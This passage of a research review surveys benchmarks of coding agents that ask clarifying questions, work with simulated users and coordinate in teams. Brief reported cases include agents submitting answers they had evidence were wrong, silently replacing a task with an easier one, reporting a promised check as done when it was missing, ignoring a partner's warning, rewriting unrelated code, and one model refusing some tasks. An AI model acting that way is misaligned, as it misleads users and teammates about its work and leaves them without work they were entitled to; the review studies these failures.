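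Agents mostly understood what the client told them. When the client had fully explained a hidden requirement, the nine models gave a wrong answer about it only 3% to 6% of the time and an incomplete answer another 2% to 15% of the time. But they stopped asking too early. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

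Li and colleagues also let the same two models keep asking questions while they coded. Luna's implementation score fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%, and both models' clarification scores fell too.

The researchers suggest that the agents mixed up new answers with assumptions already built into the code. Agents that could ask later may instead have started coding too soon and never asked, which would also fit the scores.

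### Why the two benchmarks disagree

HiL-Bench seems to show that agents rarely get the information they need, while SWE-Clar seems to show that they usually do. Much of this difference comes from how the experiments were designed, and some comes from the newer models in SWE-Clar.

SWE-Clar's prompt tells the agent to ask the client for missing agreements and lists what to check: the deliverable, how it connects to other software, its inputs and outputs, and what the client will accept. HiL-Bench gives the agent a way to ask, but the agent must notice each gap itself, usually while working. SWE-Clar scores dropped when agents could ask while coding, which suggests that the timing alone matters a great deal.

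The simulated people also behave differently. SWE-Clar's client answers a question about one workflow with that workflow's complete inputs and outputs. If the agent asks for the whole specification, the client asks which part to discuss first. HiL-Bench treats an overly broad question as irrelevant. In a validation test, its judging model rejected about 9% of valid questions. At that rate, an agent that asked one valid question about each of four blockers, without rephrasing any that were rejected, would have all four accepted only 69% of the time.

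HiL-Bench is designed so that an agent fails a task if it doesn't get the missing information. Software written for SWE-Clar also has to pass every test, but agents can work out many of the client's wishes from the supplied files or from common sense. Luna met 37.5% of the individual requirements without speaking to the client.

Junior engineers work in conditions between those of SWE-Clar and HiL-Bench. Their colleagues answer broad questions and often volunteer more than was asked, which is closer to SWE-Clar. But nobody gives them a list of what to check on each ticket, and they tend to find the gaps halfway through the work, as in HiL-Bench. Both benchmarks compare models only with each other, so neither shows how many of the deliberate gaps a graduate would notice.

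### Good questions don't guarantee good code

Clarifying questions are easier to study closely with smaller programming problems. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) pairs incomplete problems with the key questions to ask about them. In its first experiment, every model wrote correct code much less often when the requirements were ambiguous, and clarification recovered some of the loss.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to test how well newer models choose their questions. With a plain prompt that let it ask questions or write code, GPT-5.5 asked relevant questions 59% of the time but covered only 15% of the key ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 32%, the most of the four models.

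CONTRA is a procedure for finding better questions without retraining the model. The model first lists as many candidate questions as it can, with two plausible answers to each. It drops the questions that the description already answers. For each of the rest, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and runs all six on the same inputs. If the two groups give different results, the question matters and stays on the list. On the refund ticket, a program that includes chargebacks and one that leaves them out would produce different files, so the model would keep the question "do you count chargebacks?"

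With this procedure, GPT-5.5 covered 37% of the key questions, up from 15%. Its code hardly improved, passing on 64.6% of the incomplete problems instead of 62.5%. To get most of the problems right before, the model must have correctly guessed the answers to many questions it didn't ask. Asking fewer questions than the benchmark's designers would like therefore isn't always a mistake on tasks like these.

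On larger projects, agents also struggle to use what they learn. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents build 480 programs from scratch. Specifications averaging 6,764 tokens (words or parts of words) were cut down to requests of around 276, and the agents could ask up to 16 questions. They recovered between 44% and 74% of the hidden constraints. Claude Opus 4.8 did best overall, but its programs passed only 38.2% of the test cases. GPT-5.5 recovered more of the constraints than Claude but scored a point lower.

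On a subset of 50 projects, Peng and colleagues attached every available answer to the short request, so the models didn't have to ask for them. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original specification. Correct answers seem to be harder to build from than an organised document, and a junior engineer who has asked all the right people still has to organise their answers.

Professionals in other fields also leave things out of their requests. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compared each model's work with a professional's. The standard prompts give the full context. In a side experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly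 because it struggled to work out the context. It had no way to ask questions, so the result suggests that it was also weak at the other half of context-seeking, which is finding or inferring what is missing.

### Why agents ask so little

CONTRA's first step is evidence that models can tell when information is missing. When Fang and colleagues had models list possible questions in rounds, the lists contained most of the key questions after about four rounds. The same models had asked only 14% to 32% of them when left to decide on their own. But the lists also contained many useless questions, and picking out the few worth a person's time was harder than producing them.

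Agents do ask for missing information when the gap is obvious. *AM-Bench* (2026) removes parts of a request and records what agents do. In one of its printed examples, an agent with an incomplete request to filter bank transactions asked which company to look for, where to save the result and what format to use. The failures in *HiL-Bench* are subtler. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. This replaced the task with one it could do, so it had no reason to ask a question.

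But noticing a problem doesn't always stop an agent from submitting a wrong answer. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures, and it judged that in 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on database tasks, the agent had pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In 8 of those 20, Claude had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway, even though it could have asked.

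Many researchers blame training for agents' failure to ask for missing information. A coding benchmark gives a lucky guess the same credit as an informed answer, and if an agent stops to ask on SWE-bench, nobody replies and it fails. A model trained on such tasks would learn to continue without asking. Trinh and colleagues make this argument, as does *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), which found that agents could be good at asking in conversation. GPT-5-Coder, the best of the eleven agents tested, recovered 95% of the missing premises over several turns of dialogue.

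Qwen 3 Coder's behavior fits the argument well. In the Ambig-SWE experiment, it solved 47.6% of issues when it hadn't asked which files to change, and 40.2% when it had asked and received an answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that even after being told which files to change, it often searched the code for them, as if following a fixed routine for SWE-bench issues. This evidence is circumstantial. A proper test would train the same model with and without rewards for finishing tasks on its own, and none of these studies does that.

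Another explanation is the role users expect an agent to play. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the software blogger ezyang imagines a senior engineer who has just joined a large company and would read documents, talk to people and do small starter tasks before writing much code. An assistant that started asking about "relevant partner teams" would surprise people, because they expect it to get on with the request.

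Telling agents to ask questions fixes only part of the problem, so the assistant role is not the whole cause. Strong encouragement to ask cut the share of vague issues that Claude Sonnet 4 missed from 44% to 18%, but Haiku 3.5 still missed two thirds and Qwen 3 Coder missed them all. In SWE-Clar, where the prompt tells agents to clarify, even the best agent stopped asking with nearly half of the hidden requirements not fully explained. The assistant role is a poor explanation for stopping so soon, though it may explain why agents don't ask in the first place.

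How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its scaffold. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on vague instructions for running and maintaining software systems. One small OpenAI model asked roughly three times as often in the Codex scaffold as in OpenCode. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking more prominent by offering it as a tool. But every agent in HiL-Bench's asking condition had such a tool, and the agents still did not mention most of the blockers.

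Newer models still seldom ask for missing information. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users, who often leave requirements unstated when they want information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question 23% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 12%, while no other model asked more than 5% of the time. Of all the questions that models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. Yet when users said they wanted to review an action first, agents checked with them in 78% of cases. These models seem much better at following an instruction to check than at deciding that they need to.

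### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and adjusts towards whatever earns a reward. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also earned a reward equal to the fraction of the blockers it had asked about.

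After training on 120 tasks, the model had higher precision and recall on 30 new tasks and passed more of them. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve alone.

Every HiL-Bench task contains at least three blockers, so a model could score better by asking more questions in general, without learning to recognise a task that needs none. The penalty for irrelevant questions discourages this habit but doesn't test for it. *CLEAT* (2026) provides some evidence that a model can learn the distinction, using a different trained method and a mixture of vague and complete instructions. Its model asked questions about 85.6% of the vague instructions and judged correctly whether a question was necessary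 in 84% of all cases.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an even smaller model, CLARITI, only to write questions for another agent to use. They rewarded questions that the description didn't already answer, that were specific to the issue, that a user could plausibly answer, and that sought the kinds of information most closely linked to success, among which error messages ranked first. The coding agent solved 22.4% of 250 vague issues with no questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions, 36.8% with CLARITI's, and 41.6% with the full issue text. CLARITI's questions led to only three more solved issues than GPT-5's, but it asked an average of three questions per issue, while GPT-5 asked five.

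When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than not asking. A person who only knows that the page won't load can't answer a question such as "what is the internal execution order?" Learning to ask questions partly means learning what other people know, and a model can learn only a simple version of that from a simulated user that has the full issue text.

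Given these results, language models are unlikely to be permanently bad at asking for missing information. If the weakness comes mainly from what developers have rewarded, models could improve quickly once developers reward good questions, perhaps faster than they improve at coding. GPT-5.5's jump on HiL-Bench is consistent with that, but also with a general gain in ability, and one model's result isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

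## Experiments with a simulated user who adds and corrects requirements

People often work out what they want by looking at what they get, so an agent can't always finish a job alone once it has asked for a missing fact and received it. On the refund ticket, the accountant might open the corrected April export, see chargebacks in it and ask the agent to take them out. They might then notice that a partial refund appears at the full price of the order, and later want the rows sorted differently. For the third request, the agent must change code it wrote for the first while still keeping the chargebacks out.

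In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues call a bad exchange of this kind a "clarification spiral". The agent starts building on its own assumptions, the user rejects the result and adds requests, and new misunderstandings appear. The agent can forget something the user said earlier or break something that worked before (a regression).

### Vague at first, exacting later

Raghavendra and colleagues released SWE-INTERACT in June 2026 to test how agents cope with a user who adds and corrects requirements. They hand-picked 25 tasks with many layered requirements from each of three sources: SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and the refactoring part of SWE Atlas. Each agent attempted all 75 tasks in two versions. In the single-turn version, it received the complete instructions at the start. In the multi-turn version, it received a short request from a simulated user who had the complete instructions. Both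 versions used the original benchmark's tests and scoring rules.

The researchers modelled the user on the most common type in SWE-chat, a collection of logged sessions between developers and coding agents. They call this type the Expert Nitpicker, typically a senior developer who writes short, casual messages and cares about exact details. The simulated user can search and read the agent's files but can't edit code or run tests, and it has no information about what the hidden tests check. The researchers prompt it to start with a vague request and accept any reasonable plan. It becomes exacting only when it sees an implementation, then raises one problem at a time until it has covered all the requirements. If the agent asks about something the instructions don't specify, the user answers with something like "your call".

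A capable agent can infer a lot from a vague opening message. In one task, the user wanted a library catalogue to match imported authors by external identifiers as well as by name. GPT-5.5 explored the code and wrote a plan that scored 96 out of 100 for covering the user's goals, including what to do when two identifiers pointed to different authors. Gemini 3.5 Flash's plan scored 19 after the same opening message.

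The table shows the share of tasks solved, the average number of steps and the cost per attempt. The multi-turn figures are averages of two runs.

| Model | Solved, single-turn | Solved, multi-turn | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56 → 181 | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 109 → 425 | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 72 → 217 | $2.55 → $7.40 |
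| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 86 → 144 | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 54 → 175 | $2.96 → $6.10 |

The two best models solved about half as many tasks with the simulated user as with complete instructions, although they took three to four times as many steps. SWE-Clar found something similar on a smaller scale, with agents doing worse when the conversation with the client continued during the coding.

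Sonnet 4.6 lost only 2.5 points, but that doesn't show it is robust. It solved only 16 of the 75 tasks with complete instructions, so its score had little room to fall. The 95% confidence interval for its multi-turn score runs from 13% to 26%, so its performance may not have dropped at all, or may have dropped much further. The drop for Opus 4.8 is too large for chance to explain, because the top of its multi-turn interval, 34%, is below its score with complete instructions.

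The strongest model's lead over the weakest also shrank. Opus 4.8 was 29 points ahead of Sonnet 4.6 with complete instructions and 8 points ahead with the simulated user.

### Goals found and then lost

To see where the agents went wrong, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 break each task into 6 to 18 goals. Sonnet 4.6 then scored the agent's plan and every version of its code on how many goals each addressed. Some models covered more than 80% of the goals in their first plan, before the user corrected anything. Almost all of them scored lower on their first implementation, partly because the grading was more lenient for plans. Most then recovered as the user objected. By the end, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed over 90% of the goals on average.

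Yet the best of these models passed the final tests only about a quarter of the time. Nearly all passing solutions addressed at least 90% of the goals, but many that addressed every goal still failed. The best models mostly find out what the user wants but fail to implement all of it correctly.

A small loss of reliability could cause this because a single miss fails the whole task, as with the blockers in HiL-Bench. If mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each of 12 requirements right 95% of the time gets all 12 right in 54% of attempts, but one that gets each right 90% of the time gets all 12 right in only 28%. The fall for Opus 4.8 was about that large, yet a user might hardly notice an agent slipping from 95% to 90% on each requirement.

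GPT-5.5 also labelled the causes of 287 failed attempts, sometimes giving an attempt more than one label. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misreadings or bad assumptions made up about 14%. About 12% were for cases where the simulated user never mentioned something the tests required. Regressions made up the small remainder.

Forgetting often happened when a later request interacted with an earlier one. In a message-queue library, the user asked the agent to notify a program whenever it lost its place as the active receiver. Later the user asked for a way to manually make a different program the active receiver. The agent added this feature but did not notify the program being replaced. In another task, the agent wrote a rule for merging lists, revised it after the user corrected it, and then broke it during later changes.

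These labels describe the failures in general and don't explain the drop between the two versions. Opus 4.8 failed half of the tasks even with complete instructions, so many of the technical bugs would probably have occurred without any conversation. Forgetting something from an earlier turn can only happen in the multi-turn version, so it is more likely to be a new kind of failure.

Vague users can also cause regressions by prompting an agent to do too much. In *SWE-DIVE*, Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026) gave an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash a bug to fix in an astronomy library. When the agent had the full issue, it could fix the bug by changing one line. When a simulated user made only broad requests, it fixed the bug but rewrote so much other code that ten previously passing tests failed. This was one run of one task with an old, small model, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't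 show how common it is.

### Replaying real sessions

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, based their simulated users on what particular people had said. From 11,260 recorded sessions between users and coding agents, they kept 109 (fewer than 1%) in which they could restore the original code, identify what the user wanted and check the outcome on their own machines. This selection leaves out most open-ended work and anything that depends on a live service.

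For each session, a language model wrote instructions for the simulated user, based on the original user's messages and what prompted them. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user can ask a question, redirect the work, add a requirement or ask the agent to check something, but by default it says nothing. An agent that avoids the original agent's mistakes may therefore never receive the original user's complaints.

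Another model grades the final code against a list of weighted goals, and an attempt succeeds if it earns at least 85% of the points. Wu, Zhao and colleagues also count how often the user had to correct the agent. Telling the agent that its work is wrong counts as 1, and giving it a hint counts as 0.2.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Corrections per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
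| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Models that succeeded more often needed fewer corrections, with a correlation of −0.92. Most of that correlation comes from the models at the two ends of the table. Among the middle four, the GLM models succeeded less often than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 but needed slightly fewer corrections. The two measures also overlap, because an agent that writes faulty code gets corrected for it.

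The code from the original sessions passed the same grading only about 78% of the time, partly because some goals, such as explaining a change to the user, don't show up in the code. The 63% for Opus 4.8 is therefore closer to the original users' results than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

### Does the ranking carry over?

SWE-INTERACT and SWE-Together suggest that models' ranking roughly carries over from tasks with complete instructions to work with a simulated user, but their scores do not. SWE-INTERACT tests the scores directly by giving the same tasks with complete instructions and with a simulated user. The two best models with complete instructions were also the two best with the simulated user. The other three changed places, with Sonnet 4.6 moving from last to third. SWE-Together has only interactive sessions, so it can't test whether scores carry over. Its evidence on ranking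 is that newer models beat their predecessors, Opus 4.8 over Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 over GLM-5.1, as they would on an ordinary benchmark.

Skill at conversation can cancel out a modest lead in coding. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) replaces the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified with short opening requests. Agents must get the rest from a simulated user who has read the issue but can't see the code. This user mostly supplies information and doesn't review the work. The smaller GPT-5-mini solved 58.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 58.0% when both used a scaffold that told the agent to keep a list of what it still needed to know.

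When King and Flanigan switched off the user's replies on a sample of 50 problems, GPT-5 scored 44% and GPT-5-mini scored 40%. The replies added 28 points to GPT-5-mini's score but only 14 to GPT-5's. In one easy task, GPT-5 sent the user a long list of questions, many of them unnecessary, and the user answered two. GPT-5 didn't repeat an unanswered question about invalid inputs, and its solution handled them wrongly. GPT-5 still did best on the harder problems.

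### Newer models

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven newer agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks in October 2026. Its simulated user changes how it communicates from turn to turn, following patterns in 20,859 logged sessions. It might start with "The export looks off", then blame the wrong part of the program, and describe the fault precisely only on the third turn. The agent has five turns to fix one issue, or eight if the task contains two.

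The researchers report how many tasks each agent has solved after each turn, and a score that rewards solving them early. If the limit is K turns and the agent succeeds on turn k, it earns (K + 1 − k) ÷ K, and failure earns nothing. With a limit of five, success earns 1 on the first turn, 0.8 on the second and 0.2 on the fifth. A turn in which the agent only talks counts as half a turn. The researchers also ran the four leading agents on 42 ordinary benchmark tasks.

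| Model | Ordinary tasks | UserSWE, after one turn | UserSWE, after eight turns | Early-success score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.6% | 31.9% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.3% | 25.0% | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.9% | 12.5% | 81.9% | 0.561 |
| Grok-4.6 | 59.5% | 18.1% | 80.6% | 0.569 |

Fable 5.1 led by 14 points on ordinary tasks but finished last of the four after eight turns, partly because it refused some tasks, which counted as failures. The final differences are also small for a sample of 72 tasks. The researchers could reliably separate only 5 of the 55 pairs among the eleven agents by final success, and 17 by the early-success score. Larger differences persisted to the end, with Kimi K3 finishing at 56.9%.

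Scores of around 80% on UserSWE don't show that newer models have overcome the problem in SWE-INTERACT. UserSWE's tasks cover only one or two bugs, and its framework runs the hidden tests after every turn and uses the results to choose what the simulated user mentions next. A real user, such as an accountant checking an export, usually wouldn't always know which parts were still wrong.

Which new model is best may depend on the person using it. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, November 2026) replayed 58 of SWE-Together's sessions with five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The top model varied with the user's habits, such as whether they gave details at the start or made requests only when a particular situation arose. The study also replayed the sessions of 16 people who use coding agents, and 14 of them changed their ranking of the agents after reading how three different agents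 would have handled their own work. Users can also differ in what they need. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) gives the example of a shop owner who can't install software and so needs the finished work in another form.

### Whether the simulated users are realistic

Which agent scores higher can depend on which model plays the user. In SWE-INTERACT, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 25.3% to 22.7% when Opus 4.7 played the user, but Opus 4.8 won by 30.7% to 24.0% when GPT-5.5 did. As a user, GPT-5.5 inspected the agent's work four to five times as often as Opus 4.7 and spread its requirements over more turns.

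One-at-a-time corrections explain only a small part of the fall in scores. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral user, who handed over the requirements when asked. With this user, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of tasks, respectively 4 and 7 points more than with the nitpicker but still about 20 points less than with complete written instructions. The simulated user may have failed to pass on some details, and some agents may have stopped when the user approved unfinished work.

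The failures in which the user never mentioned a requirement come from flaws in the benchmark. In one, the tests called a function with one argument, but the user had described it as taking two. If 12% of Opus 4.8's failed attempts would have passed without these flaws, its score would rise to about 35%, still far below 50.7%.

Simulated users can seem real without reacting as the real person would. Wu, Zhao and colleagues asked four annotators to pick the real user from pairs of sessions, and they chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is close to chance. But when Kim and colleagues replayed sessions with SWE-Together's simulated user, it passively accepted the agent's work or told the agent to continue at least once in 96% of the replays. This tended to happen when the agent departed from the original session and no recorded message fitted. SWE-Together may therefore undercount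 corrections for agents that make new kinds of mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a simulated user responds to better behavior. They told one agent to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. The second agent should do better, judged by both its success and how many messages the user had to send. With their own simulated user, the second agent won 66% of comparisons, against 56% with SWE-Together's and 51% with SWE-INTERACT's, where 50% is chance. They adapted SWE-INTERACT's user to tasks it wasn't designed for and ran all the simulated users on one cheap model, so the original versions might do better. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a closer match between another simulated developer and the real one. In 60% of 171 cases, the simulated developer's follow-up message contained everything the real developer had asked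 for, and in 11% it contained none of it.

The largest comparisons of simulated users with live people come from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulated users brought the same 165 problems to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who volunteered more information and complained less. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), simulated users made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest ones.

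Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to coding. If they do, real users would be harder to work with than simulated ones, and agents would lose more than SWE-INTERACT suggests. But its nitpicker may be too demanding. In 70% of sessions in Kim and colleagues' replays, it asked for work the real user had never requested, such as another review or another run of the checks.

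## Experiments with teammates and simulated colleagues

In the experiments described so far, the agent wrote software by itself for another person. Colleagues, however, have their own work to do. On the refund ticket, the new hire and the colleague with the half-finished rewrite could undo each other's work. Researchers test this part of the job by giving two or more agents overlapping tasks.

### Two features in one function

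Khatua, Zhu and colleagues built the best-known of these tests, *CooperBench* (January 2026), from real pull requests in 12 open-source libraries. They wrote further features that developers might add at the same time, and paired the features into 652 tasks. Each of two agents gets the description of one feature and its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any point but can't see each other's files. When both have finished, a script merges their patches and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all of these tests.

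The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers checked that all the features for a given version of a library can work together. But in 77% of the tasks, the two reference solutions conflict when merged because they edit the same lines, so two agents that don't coordinate will usually produce conflicting changes.

One task uses Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for things like web pages. Its "groupby" filter sorts a list into groups, such as users by city. Agent 1 has to add a case_sensitive option, off by default, that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. Agent 2 has to add a reverse option that lists the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the opening lines of the same function.

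The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words. Agent 1 gave the exact line numbers it was editing and told Agent 2 to put reverse straight after case_sensitive. To avoid a conflict, Agent 2 included both options in its patch and reported that case_sensitive was on by default. Agent 1 had said it should be off, but neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed. Khatua and colleagues point out that a single message confirming the default would have prevented the failure.

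### What working in pairs costs

The comparison is with a single agent that builds both features alone. The percentages below come from the paper's counts of solved tasks.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% | 62% |
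| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 6% | 5% | 73% |

The paper gives several figures for the loss that don't obviously agree. Its abstract gives an average drop of 30%, its introduction puts the two leading models at around 50% below their solo scores, and its appendix gives a pooled loss of 41%. The counts imply a loss of 42% for GPT-5 and 45% for Claude, so "around 50%" is a loose rounding. Adding up the counts for all five models gives 46%, and the appendix gets 41% by weighting each difficulty band equally. The 30% looks too low by any of these methods. The abstract of the later conference version has "at least 30%", which fits the counts.

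Some of the tasks may be faulty. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 pairs as broken. If no agent could have passed those, GPT-5's scores on the rest would be about 67% alone and 39% with a partner. Both are higher than in the table, but the proportion lost by working with a partner would be the same.

The five models in this experiment rank in the same order alone and in pairs, although their scores don't carry over. The gaps between them also change a lot. MiniMax solved 95 more tasks than Qwen3-Coder when each worked alone, but only four more in pairs. Khatua and colleagues conclude that coding ability doesn't predict coordination ability. This is true if coordination is measured by the share of its solo score that a model keeps in pairs, but the better coders still finished more of the shared work.

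A solo agent has one advantage, because it reads both descriptions and sees all of the code, so perhaps anyone would do worse after splitting the work. In the conference version, presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents under the same constraints solved three out of ten. When they looked only at pairs of features that each agent could build on its own, the best models still failed about half of them. This second result is the stronger evidence that coding difficulty doesn't explain the agents' failures. The human result provides a comparison that HiL-Bench and SWE-Clar lack, though it doesn't show how graduates in their first month would do.

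Success fell further as teams grew. On 46 tasks, it dropped from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent adds another feature that has to work, and features succeed or fail independently, chance alone would lower success from 69% to 57% with three agents and 47% with four. Poor coordination would account for the rest of the drop. Team size may matter less for newer models. In *CoCoBench* (2026), where agents act together in a simulated physical environment instead of writing code, average success fell only from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were comparatively stable.

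### What the messages achieve

Agents in CooperBench spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Khatua and colleagues reran the tasks with messaging switched off to measure its effect. GPT-5 passed 28% of the tasks either way, and no model did significantly better with messaging on.

Messages did prevent some merge conflicts. With an ordinary merge, pairs of GPT-5 agents passed 14% of the tasks without messages and 20% with them. The gap closed after the benchmark applied two further steps, first keeping both sides of each conflict and then using a small trained model to resolve what remained. In a real team, a colleague would have to make those repairs by hand, so messages are probably more useful than the final scores suggest.

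Patches conflicted in 29% of runs when an agent sent a plan in its first turn and in 52% when none did. In runs without conflicts, agents also mentioned more line numbers and file names and sent more plans per question. Khatua and colleagues interpret the questions as a symptom of trouble, because agents that are already confused ask more of them. These are correlations, so they don't prove that telling agents to plan early would help.

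To explain the failures, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each to one cause:

- **Wrong expectations (42%).** One agent says what it is doing, and the other carries on as if it weren't. In one run, an agent announced that it would call a function its partner was writing, then wrote its own code as though that function wouldn't exist.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it done. After the merge, the check was missing.
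- **Poor communication (26%).** An agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and its partner never answered.

With only 50 runs, the order of the three could easily change. The boundaries between them are also debatable. The conference version combines the first two and adds a new problem, trouble with the version control tools programmers use to share and merge code.

Some failures look more like disregard than confusion. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reprints an exchange in which one agent warned that adding a certain section would cause a conflict, and the other replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part. The article suggests that a person would be unlikely to ignore such a warning because doing so would damage the relationship. An agent has no continuing relationship with its partner to protect.

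Khatua and colleagues offer a different hypothesis. Developers train models to check claims instead of trusting them, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead the model. In CooperBench, an agent can't check what its partner claims to have written because it has no access to the partner's copy. This restriction is also the least realistic part of the design, since the new hire on the refund ticket could open the colleague's branch and read it.

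### Newer models and shared code

Later experiments gave the agents that access. In May 2026 the benchmark's site, CooperBench (2026), reported results for GPT-5.5 on nearly all the tasks. In one arrangement, two agents worked as equals and exchanged code through git, the standard version control tool. In another, the agents shared a task list and a folder, and one agent led and combined the two patches at the end.

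| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two equals sharing code | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Lead and member | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

Two agents working as equals still scored 5 points lower than one agent, whereas GPT-5 had lost 20. Nearly three quarters of their failures came from merged code that didn't run, so they mostly failed at combining their work. The team with a lead and a member beat the single agent, although it took longer and used two agents.

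Better coding explains little of this. ProKil (2026), a developer on the project, reports results for GPT-5.5 on a subset of 50 tasks in the pull request *docs: team-harness ablation report*. Pairs that could only exchange messages passed 26%, about the same as GPT-5 on the full set. When they could share code through git, they passed 56%. The lead-and-member team passed 62%, but only 30% without its shared folder. The two models ran in different scaffolds on different samples, so the comparison is loose. Still, seeing a partner's code seems to have helped GPT-5.5 far more than reading messages about it.

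Small differences between these arrangements may be noise. In ProKil's run, two agents working as equals scored 56% on the 50 tasks and a single agent scored 48%. In the later report, the pair scored 50% and the single agent 54%.

Du and colleagues built Relic to make agents keep their promises. Agents propose team rules after something goes wrong, such as requiring a second agent to review any change to shared code. Once the team adopts a rule, the software enforces it. On 47 CooperBench tasks, a pair using Relic passed 28 and a single agent passed 26, a difference too small to show which does better.

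In another experiment in the same paper, new agents that inherited no rules got 25.4% of the required behavior right on a set of software projects. Agents that received another team's rules as text got 34.6%, and agents whose software also enforced those rules got 41.2%.

### Measuring coordination itself

A merged patch shows whether a team succeeded but little about how it worked. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) of University College London recorded every message agents sent and the files they read and wrote with their tools, across 1,902 runs. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in teams of up to 16.

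The researchers built two kinds of task. In the first, they split one specification into four parts and distributed them among the team, which had to reassemble it. In the second, each agent was responsible for one or more steps in a chain of calculations and had to agree with neighbouring agents on what passed between them.

On the first task, the average number of messages rose from 6 with two agents to 71 with eight. Because a message reaches only one agent and a file can inform all of them, the researchers also tested a rule that all coordination had to go through shared files. With eight agents, this cut the text the models generated by about 42%. On the chain task, the same rule increased it by about 10%, because those agents already passed their work along in files. The rule therefore reduces text only for teams that would otherwise keep repeating themselves in messages.

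In one chain of eight calculations, the tax step was supposed to pass an unrounded figure to the next step, which would round everything once at the end. Teams of two or four agents succeeded in nine out of ten runs, since one agent owned both steps. With eight agents, each step had a different owner, and all ten runs failed. Those teams all discussed rounding but never settled it.

In Destefanis and Aste's experiment, giving one agent the title of coordinator, with no extra duties, made no reliable difference to success. This seems to contradict the results for the lead-and-member team in CooperBench, but the lead there also had to combine the code and submit it.

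The study also shows how much teams can vary from run to run. The researchers collected two sets of runs without a coordinator, using identical prompts and the same model. On the chain task, the number of messages was very similar in both sets. On the divided specification, it differed significantly in 13 of 27 configurations, one of which averaged 31.4 messages per run in one set and 2.0 in the other. The agents had more freedom to organise themselves on that task, and apparently did so differently each time. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of how a given team of agents will behave, and a manager can't assume that an arrangement that worked on one ticket will work the same way on the next.

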